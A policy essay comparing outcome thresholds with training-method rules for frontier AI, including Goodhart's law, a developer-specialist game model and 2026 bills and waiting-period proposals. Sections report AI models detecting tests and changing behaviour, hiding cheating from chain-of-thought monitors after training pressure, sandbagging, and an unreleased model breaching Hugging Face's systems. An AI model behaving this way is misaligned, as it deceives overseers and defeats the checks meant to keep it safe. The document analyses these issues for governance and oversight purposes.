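# Regulating Frontier AI by Outcome Thresholds While Leaving Training Methods Open

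## What an outcome threshold is and what it leaves to the developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on each, and a single model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate a computer. Some of these abilities are dangerous if misused, and several governments have begun to regulate the developers. One way to do this is to set an outcome threshold, which is a measured level that a model or developer must reach or stay below, whatever methods the developer used. The main alternatives are rules on how developers train models and on how they manage risk.

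Suppose a legislature wants to keep AI models from helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus. It could write the rule in three ways:

- As a method rule: before training, developers must remove from their data every paper that explains how to make viruses spread more easily.
- As an outcome threshold: in a supervised trial, untrained volunteers who use the model may score at most 5 points higher on a virus-making exam than volunteers who have only a search engine.
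- As a management duty: developers must work out how their model could help someone make a virus, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and have an outside auditor check that they did.

The choice between regulating methods and regulating outcomes is much older than AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which draws on food safety, chemical plants and pollution, describes three stages at which a regulator can intervene: when an organisation plans, when it acts and when it produces outputs. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. Method rules apply at the acting stage, and for AI they cover how a model is trained, including its data, computing power, procedure and timing. A rule on outputs, which regulatory scholars call a performance standard, fixes a measurable result and leaves the means open. An outcome threshold for AI is meant to be a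 rule of this kind.

An outcome threshold leaves the developer a lot of room. To meet the virus threshold, a company could filter its training data, train the model to refuse certain questions, or put a separate program between the model and the user to block dangerous answers. Any of these might pass, but a blocking program on the company's servers gives no protection once someone has stolen a copy of the model. A regulator who worries about theft therefore has to test the model with the blocking program switched off. Even a rule that leaves training entirely open has to specify what to test and in what condition.

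An outcome threshold also needs a number and a procedure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a high-level principle. That principle names a result, but no one can measure it as written. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that binding principles of this sort work more like liability after the fact than like a performance standard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a stricter test of a good threshold, under which several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model.

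### Where in a model's development a rule can apply

A developer first collects and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from these data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by showing it worked examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer then adds software around the model, such as filters on harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or carry out long tasks. The developer may use the system internally, sell access to it or publish the model for anyone to download, and usually keeps updating the system after release.

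The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes these stages and notes that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. This matters for regulation because a legal test would become part of that cycle, and the model could end up shaped to the test even if nobody cheated.

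A developer can estimate the computing power of a training run before it starts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, but generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until after training. A method rule can therefore apply before pretraining, but an outcome threshold mostly cannot, unless the regulator tests partly trained versions during the run or makes permission for the next run depend on the last model's results. An outcome threshold can apply before further training, internal use, or release, and at any time afterwards.

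Internal use should be a separate item on that list. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A threshold that applied only at release would not have covered that model when the breach happened.

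### From training method to harm

Several loosely connected steps separate a rule from the harm it is supposed to prevent. The training method shapes the model's properties, which may or may not show up in a test score. The score predicts how the model behaves in use, and that behavior sometimes leads to harm.

Training is so sensitive to small differences that, as Coglianese and Crum note, a developer cannot make exactly the same model twice. A rule on training methods therefore leaves the model's properties uncertain. The model's test score depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting it to show the most it can do, so a capable model scores low when testers make little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation gap between test scores and conduct in use. Tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out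 many of the complications of real tasks. They can also understate it, if users have more time and better tools than the testers had. Whether dangerous conduct ends in harm depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared.

A regulator can set a threshold at any point in the chain from computing power to capability to risk, but the points that are easier to measure are usually less relevant. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but it is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions with such nested proxies are especially likely to drift away from their purpose. For instance, when better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, a fixed limit misses models it should cover.

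The "outcome" in this debate is usually a test score or an estimated risk, so the word is a little misleading. An agency that measures what comes out of a chimney is measuring the pollutant itself, but an AI regulator who wants to act before release can't wait to count attacks and must use proxies for harm. An outcome threshold is still closer to the harm than a rule about training methods.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

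Most existing thresholds concern capability, or what a model can do. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and these commonly set levels of dangerous capability that require stronger protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting as of August 2026, has two such levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. The levels are described in words, so OpenAI also sets test scores in advance, called indicative thresholds, to signal that a model may have reached a level.

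A safeguard threshold concerns how well a model's protections hold. It might require that skilled testers given 100 hours get the model to answer no more than 2 of 50 forbidden questions. The two kinds of threshold work naturally as a pair. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the capability threshold, or if they were above it and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

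Risk thresholds are defined directly in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a plant as the acceptable limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sketch an AI equivalent in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

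In principle, a risk threshold is the best kind because it concerns what society cares about. But the risks are hard to quantify because AI has little accident data, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement. Even the baseline is disputed. A regulator could compare a new model with a world without AI or with a world that already contains competitors' models, but the second baseline could let each company justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. Company practice falls short of even this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework no credit for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions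 of dollars in damage, but attaches no probabilities to specific risks.

### Trigger, pass mark and ceiling

The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as what the threshold measures, because they determine whether the developer wants a higher or lower score. Gaming means raising or lowering a score without a matching change in what the score is meant to represent.

A trigger is a threshold that brings a model under the law's duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses an amount of computing power. When the trigger is a test score, a developer may want a low score to avoid those duties. It can make little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities, test an early version, or stop developing the model just below the threshold.

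A pass mark is a threshold that a model must reach before the developer may train it further, use it or release it. This reverses the developer's incentive, since it now wants a high score. It can get one by training the model on questions that resemble the test or by submitting whichever version happened to score best.

A ceiling is a level of capability, or of capability growth, that no developer may exceed without permission. As with a trigger, the developer wants a low score, but it has more at stake, because crossing a trigger only brings extra duties. Customers pay for capability and rivals compete on it, so a ceiling rewards a company for having capability and hiding it. A company could also get around a limit on growth by splitting one large jump into several small ones, or by inflating its previous model's score so that the new one seems less of an advance.

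Secret questions help against a developer who trains to the test, but not against a model that underperforms on purpose. Both problems can arise at once with the same company if a law uses a biology exam as a trigger and a safeguard test as a pass mark. Koessler and colleagues expect that thresholds based on estimated risk would also encourage artificially low estimates, which are hard to challenge because they depend so much on judgement.

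### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general form of this worry in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. He argued that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Its basic model closely resembles a pass mark. A regulator cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so it looks at a metric M and permits only what scores at or above a cutoff c.

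In the regressional form, the metric is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and submits the one with the best safety score has partly selected for luck. If the true safety of models averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the test error has the same spread, and both follow a bell curve, then a model that scores 70 has an expected true level of only 60. Selection still helps, but by less than the score suggests, and a regulator who knows the size of the error can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form to beat.

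That reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a lower true value, so raising an already high pass mark lowers the true value of what passes.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a metric pushes a system outside the range in which the metric tracked its intended goal. Among ordinary models, those that give fewer harmful answers may well have better judgement. But if developers push the number of harmful answers to zero, the model that scores best may be one that refuses nearly everything, including a nurse's question about drug doses.

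The causal form occurs when a developer acts on something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training a model hard against an automated grader, gives a simple example. Informative answers tend to be both good and long. A grader may therefore learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

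In the adversarial form, someone whose aims differ from the regulator's manipulates the metric. A law with penalties practically creates this situation because it gives developers a reason to care about the score itself. Emissions law gave carmakers the same reason, and some built diesel engines that ran clean in the test. An AI model can be a second adversary. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. By February 2026 some models could tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

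### Three positions

Supporters of outcome thresholds want governments to set the results that models must achieve and let developers choose their training methods. Others would also regulate training, arguing that a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous because of how it was trained. Supporters of management-based regulation, including Coglianese and Crum, would require developers to identify and control their own risks, subject to outside audits, because no regulator can list in advance every problem that a technology this versatile might cause.

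Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether anyone can measure a dangerous outcome before it happens, well enough to base a legal decision on the result. If so, the case for leaving methods open is strong, and if not, a threshold may only certify that a model is good at tests. Another is how far developers, and the models themselves, will game the tests once money and permission depend on them. A legislature may well want a composite score, which combines the results of several tests into one number, because a law with a single threshold is simpler to apply. But a developer could then offset a bad result on one danger with good results on others.

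## The case for setting thresholds and leaving training methods open

The case for outcome thresholds rests mostly on the fact that AI developers know far more about training models than governments do. A company that trains frontier models learns which data make a model dangerous, which safeguards break and what each fix costs. The regulator learns these things later, often from the company, so when it prescribes training methods it has to guess at answers that developers can find by testing.

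Schuett and colleagues give an example of a very specific rule, a requirement to refine models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Under such a rule, a developer who found a better technique would still have to use this one, and even careless use would comply. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

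Legislation is also slow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to come into effect. A rule on training methods in such a law would apply to models that nobody had designed when Congress voted. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, makes a similar complaint about fixed rules in a statement on Capitol Releases, and wants independent verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". He also calls the technology hard to measure, which is a problem for regulating it by results.

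The argument from information depends on several assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast, and that many safety practices are immature. They think developers are best placed to invent better practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. They also expect frontier developers to cope with some legal uncertainty.

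If these assumptions fail, more specific rules may be preferable. For example, if every developer agreed on how to stop thieves from copying a model, a government could require that protection and would gain little by letting each company devise its own. The same would be true if the regulator hired enough people who had trained frontier models. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based over time, and they urge governments to build expertise quickly.

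These arguments support leaving methods open more strongly than they support numerical thresholds. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, while regulators and outside parties closely oversee how developers comply. A numerical threshold is a specific rule, although it applies to results rather than methods. A government that understands the risks too poorly to tell developers how to train may also understand them too poorly to decide that 5 extra points on a virus-making exam are acceptable and 6 are not. Supporters of thresholds can reply that results are easier to judge, because people can compare what volunteers do with the model and with a search engine without knowing how the developer trained the model.

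A numerical threshold also lets the public see what the law requires. A voter can understand a rule that a model may not raise an untrained person's exam score by more than 5 points, and can object that 5 is too many. Very few people can judge whether a company filters its training data well enough. A threshold can therefore provide the certainty of a specific rule without fixing training methods in law, provided that the score measures what the public thinks it measures.

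### What the freedom is worth

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, must each remove 10 units of risk from their models. Filtering training data costs Ash $2 million per unit of risk removed and Birch $5 million. Building safeguards around a finished model costs Ash $5 million per unit and Birch $2 million.

If the regulator requires both companies to filter their data, Ash pays $20 million and Birch pays $50 million, or $70 million in total. Requiring safeguards from both also costs $70 million. If the regulator sets only a threshold of 10 units, each company uses the method it is good at and pays $20 million. The total is then $40 million for the same reduction in risk.

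To get the same result by ordering Ash to filter and Birch to build safeguards, the regulator would have to know their costs, and each company has a reason to exaggerate the cost of whatever it doesn't want to do. With a threshold, the regulator doesn't need to know these costs. The saving may also grow over time. If Birch discovers a new method that costs $1 million a unit, it can switch at once and save another $10 million. Under a method rule, Birch would first have to persuade the regulator to change the rule, so it would have less reason to look for new methods.

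The example assumes that a unit of risk is equally bad in either company's model, that the methods have no side effects, and that it costs no more to test results than to inspect methods. Above all, it assumes that the regulator measures risk correctly.

Suppose instead that Birch's safeguards lower its measured risk by 10 units but its true risk by only 4, because a thief who copies the model can remove them. Birch will still choose the safeguards, since they are the cheapest way to pass. Together the companies remove 14 units of true risk instead of 20. Requiring both to filter their data would cost $30 million more and remove 6 more units, so the method rule is better if the public values removing a unit of risk at more than $5 million, as it may well do when the risk is an epidemic.

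Developers who may choose any method will look for the cheapest way to pass, so the efficiency argument depends on how well the test measures safety. If a trick raises the test score for $1 million a unit, both companies will use it and spend $20 million between them without making anyone safer.

### How high to set the threshold, and for whom

In the example, the law requires 10 units and the result is 10 units. But companies also react to each other, and a low threshold can leave people less safe than no threshold at all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a model from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

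The model has a developer, who makes a general-purpose AI, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next the developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and then the specialist chooses how much to add. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the full model they also choose a level of performance, but the effect appears even when they choose only safety.

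In the simple version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and the cost of a company's contribution rises with its square, so each further improvement costs more than the last. To see what happens, suppose that revenue is 2 for every unit of final safety and the companies split it equally. If the developer contributes *g* and the finished product has safety *s*, then:

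- the developer earns *s* − *g*²
- the specialist earns *s* − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.5, because any further improvement would cost the company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product then has a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.8. The product was already safer than that, but the developer can now contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.8 anyway. The developer then earns 0.8, which is more than 0.75. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the specialist's earnings fall to 0.16.

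Suppose the regulator instead requires at least 0.6 from the developer and at least 1.2 in the finished product. Each company contributes 0.6, and both earn more than they did without regulation:

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

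Both companies gain because each pays the whole cost of its own contribution but receives only half of the revenue, so both stop too early when left alone. Each would do more if it could be sure that the other would too, and the law provides that assurance. But if the regulator keeps raising both minimums in proportion, the companies' earnings peak at a final safety level of 2, and above 4 they would build nothing because they would lose money by building.

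Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern when performance also matters. In a simulation with one developer and three specialists, setting a minimum for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented these declines.

The result is a good reason not to exempt the companies that train the underlying models when setting thresholds for makers of medical or legal applications. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks. A weak threshold backfires only if the developer would have invested in safety without a law, which in the simple version happens because customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but few customers will pay extra for a model that can't help a stranger make a virus. A developer who spends little on preventing this has little spending to cut when a weak threshold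 is introduced. For the same reason, a strong threshold is less likely to make the developer richer, so the government may have to impose it against the industry's wishes. The result also rests on the assumption that the regulator can see the true level of safety, as in the example of Ash and Birch.

### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would impose thresholds directly on frontier developers. They contain quite a few numbers, but hardly any are minimum safety levels for models.

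In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. Its clearest numbers are triggers, which determine who must comply. The proposed law would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic suggests that a trigger based on capability may make sense later, as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, and wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

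Developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would then publish its own view of those risks. Under one enforcement option, the government could act if the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. The framework doesn't define "significant" with a number. One suggested limit on overreach would bar the enforcing agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so the evaluator's judgement could determine whether the government can act.

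In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The draft puts numbers on the severity of the harm but not on its probability, which it addresses only with the word "imminent". It is therefore unclear whether a judge could halt a model that evaluators think has a 1% chance of causing a thousand deaths within a year.

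In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns this into five principles for legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, one of them would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the same principle as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further.

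The principle combines a capability threshold with a safeguard threshold that would rise with capability. For instance, safeguards might need to withstand skilled testers for 100 hours on a model that finds simple software flaws, and for 5,000 hours on a model that could shut down a power grid. A fixed safeguard threshold would be too strict for the weaker model or too lax for the stronger one.

Under this principle, a company that wants to build a stronger model must first improve its safeguards, so it has a commercial reason to put good people on the problem, and it can choose how they solve it. Another of Amodei's principles would have government agencies or authorised outsiders do the testing. La Nación lists all five principles, but the only number in its list is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Neither account gives a capability level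 or a required strength for the safeguards.

In the same essay, Amodei also writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained". A regulator who takes this seriously might not want to leave training entirely to the developer.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is sponsored by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who come from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. In the later discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The government would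 set safety standards as pass marks that models would have to meet.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them. The wording that Hashim and colleagues quote gives no rate. It seems to have each company set its own bounds, although CAISI would presumably have some say in whether they are tight enough.

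Limiting growth in capability is harder than limiting its level, because the regulator needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. If one model goes from 40% to 60% on an exam and another goes from 80% to 100%, both have gained 20 points, but they may not have gained the same amount of capability. The exam also can't measure any further progress by the second model, so its developer could comply with the limit even if the model kept improving.

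A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could supply some of the missing measurements. Two House members introduced it in August. CAISI would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and could ask developers to estimate how much of their work no human reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Participation would be voluntary, so the fastest-growing companies could decline.

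Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues mention no score or level of risk that would earn approval. If the decision rests on an official's overall impression, developers can only guess what would be enough.

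Schiff's reason for a binding law resembles the argument about the developer and the specialist. In October he said that voluntary promises are hard to sustain because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A common threshold would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies the law covers.

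### Leaving the numbers for later

A law can require safety standards without saying what to test or what result is good enough. Such a law has few of the advantages of an outcome threshold until someone specifies the test and the passing score, because companies can't find the cheapest way to reach an unspecified level and the public can't see what the law requires.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this kind of objection to a blueprint for frontier AI regulation. The blueprint's assessment requirement could be enforced only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also relies on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. The institute thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.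 It criticises the blueprint's treatment of liability for severe harm on similar grounds, because the blueprint offers a single principle and leaves someone else to write a usable standard.

The usual reply is that a regulator can set the numbers after the law has passed. Under Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and would develop the thresholds with developers, academic researchers and security experts, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A regulator can revise such thresholds as models improve without waiting for the legislature to amend the statute. This approach also fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles and become more specific later.

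The reply is convincing about numbers that the regulator could set but should be free to change, but less so where nobody yet knows how to make the measurement. Moran's thresholds would only determine who must report incidents, so setting them badly would mean missing reports or unnecessary paperwork. A regulator that sets a pass mark for release badly may approve a dangerous model or keep a useful one off the market.

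Delegating the decision also gives developers a second chance to lobby. They hold much of the information the regulator needs, and a company that expects to score 70 has a reason to push for a pass mark of 65. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to publish its evidence and by setting a deadline for the first threshold.

Some of the work could start before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and those auditors will have to decide what to measure. The SAFE AI Act's 18 months would give CAISI more time to develop tests, though Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given how fast AI is moving.

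## The case for also regulating how models are trained

An outcome threshold works only if regulators have a model to test and enough time to act on the result. People who also want rules on training doubt that regulators will always have both. Few of them object to testing, but they argue that some harm happens before the test, that some training methods make the test unreliable, and that some failures cannot be fixed afterwards. They also think a regulator can count the chips and days used in training more reliably than it can measure how dangerous a model is.

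A government could address harm that occurs before a model's release, such as the breach of Hugging Face, by requiring tests before internal use. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that even perfect tests would not be enough. As a company gets closer to a dangerous model, it accumulates algorithms, data and unfinished models that someone could steal, and tests of the company's own deployments would not detect the theft. This argument supports strict security rules at least as much as limits on training. Westover, who writes for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, concedes that weak security doesn't obviously mean developers should pause now, because better models might help them secure their systems.

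### Training against the test

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of cheating or deception, usually with a second AI model as a monitor. If a regulator sets an outcome threshold for how often the monitor may flag a problem, the developer can meet it by penalising the model during training whenever the monitor does so. This training can make the model misbehave less, or it can teach the model to leave the same misbehaviour out of its chain of thought.

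Suppose the model cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 40 of those cases. After this training, it cheats on 30 and the monitor catches 1. The measured rate falls by more than 97% and the true rate by 40%, while undetected cases rise from 10 to 29.

In experiments published in 2025 as *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its intentions in its chain of thought. The researchers advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

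Supporters of outcome thresholds can't easily reject this argument, because the threshold stops working without a rule about training. A short rule could bar developers from training a model against the measure the regulator uses to judge it. Keeping the regulator's monitor secret would help, but once training has made a model's intentions undetectable to one monitor, another monitor probably won't detect them either.

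OpenAI's Astra provides weaker evidence. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez doesn't say that OpenAI had trained Astra on safety tests or on its chain of thought, so this supports the argument only indirectly. But if safety tests and chains of thought are already this unreliable, regulators have good reason to stop developers from training models in ways that make them less reliable.

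### When a failed test comes too late

A carmaker can recall cars that fail an emissions test, but nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied or a virus that is already spreading. Westover compares waiting for a failed test to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

Regulators could set the threshold well below the dangerous level, but this reliably gives a warning only if each new model improves by less than the gap between the two. Suppose models become dangerous at 70 points on some scale and the threshold is 60. A developer whose models gain 5 points at a time will get a warning, but one whose next model jumps from 55 to 75 won't. The safety margin is therefore useful only if something limits the size of the jumps. Because regulators can't measure a jump in advance, they may have to limit what goes into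 training.

How much to give up for this protection depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making them that small would require many years of slowdown. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so Lifland concludes that a slowdown this long probably requires an international agreement.

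### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He points out that Anthropic has used models for routine parts of this work for years, such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor, which then builds its own, without any human involvement or understanding. Under his proposal, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

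The proposal lets companies train the model however they like. As worded, it also lets them sell the model during the wait, so it would slow research but do little to prevent misuse.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, proposes a more detailed design. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and sends an auditor a hash of each one. The hash is a short code computed from the checkpoint's exact contents, so the auditor can later confirm that the developer has not swapped in another version. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early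 to deal with a specific incident.

The developer could continue training during the wait, because having to stop would give it a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This would make it harder to avoid the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, since the small ones would add up against the same baseline. Deciding what counts as "substantially more capable" still requires a capability test, so even a rule about how companies use their models can depend on a measured outcome.

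A 60-day wait sets a developer's research back by less than 60 days, because its staff can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, then 60 days of work with the old one achieves as much as 50 days with the new one, and the developer loses 10 days. If the new model would double the pace, the developer loses 30 days. This loss recurs with each generation, and it grows as AI does more of the research.

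Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland have both estimated the total effect:

| Wait before use in AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
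| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide only a fraction of that time, although the agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than its initial length.

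Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models for 14 days after training it. The company calls this an experiment and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, may lengthen the wait over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words, but Lifland sees some value in practising the technique.

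Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In December 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so most of its progress did too. The delay did improve security. Amodei says Anthropic moved more staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. People who worry mainly about theft may value that improvement more than a few days' delay in dangerous capabilities.

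### Blocking a training run and banning superintelligence

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model if that would present an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government would have to follow a well-defined procedure before blocking anything.

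Before a training run there is no new model to test, so officials would have to judge the run by the previous model's results, the planned computing power and the company's security. A government could then stop a run without having written any rule about training methods, but officials would have a lot of discretion. Lifland supports this power and thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. Westover expects such judgements to give way under pressure to continue, and would rather begin with rules that don't depend on them, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

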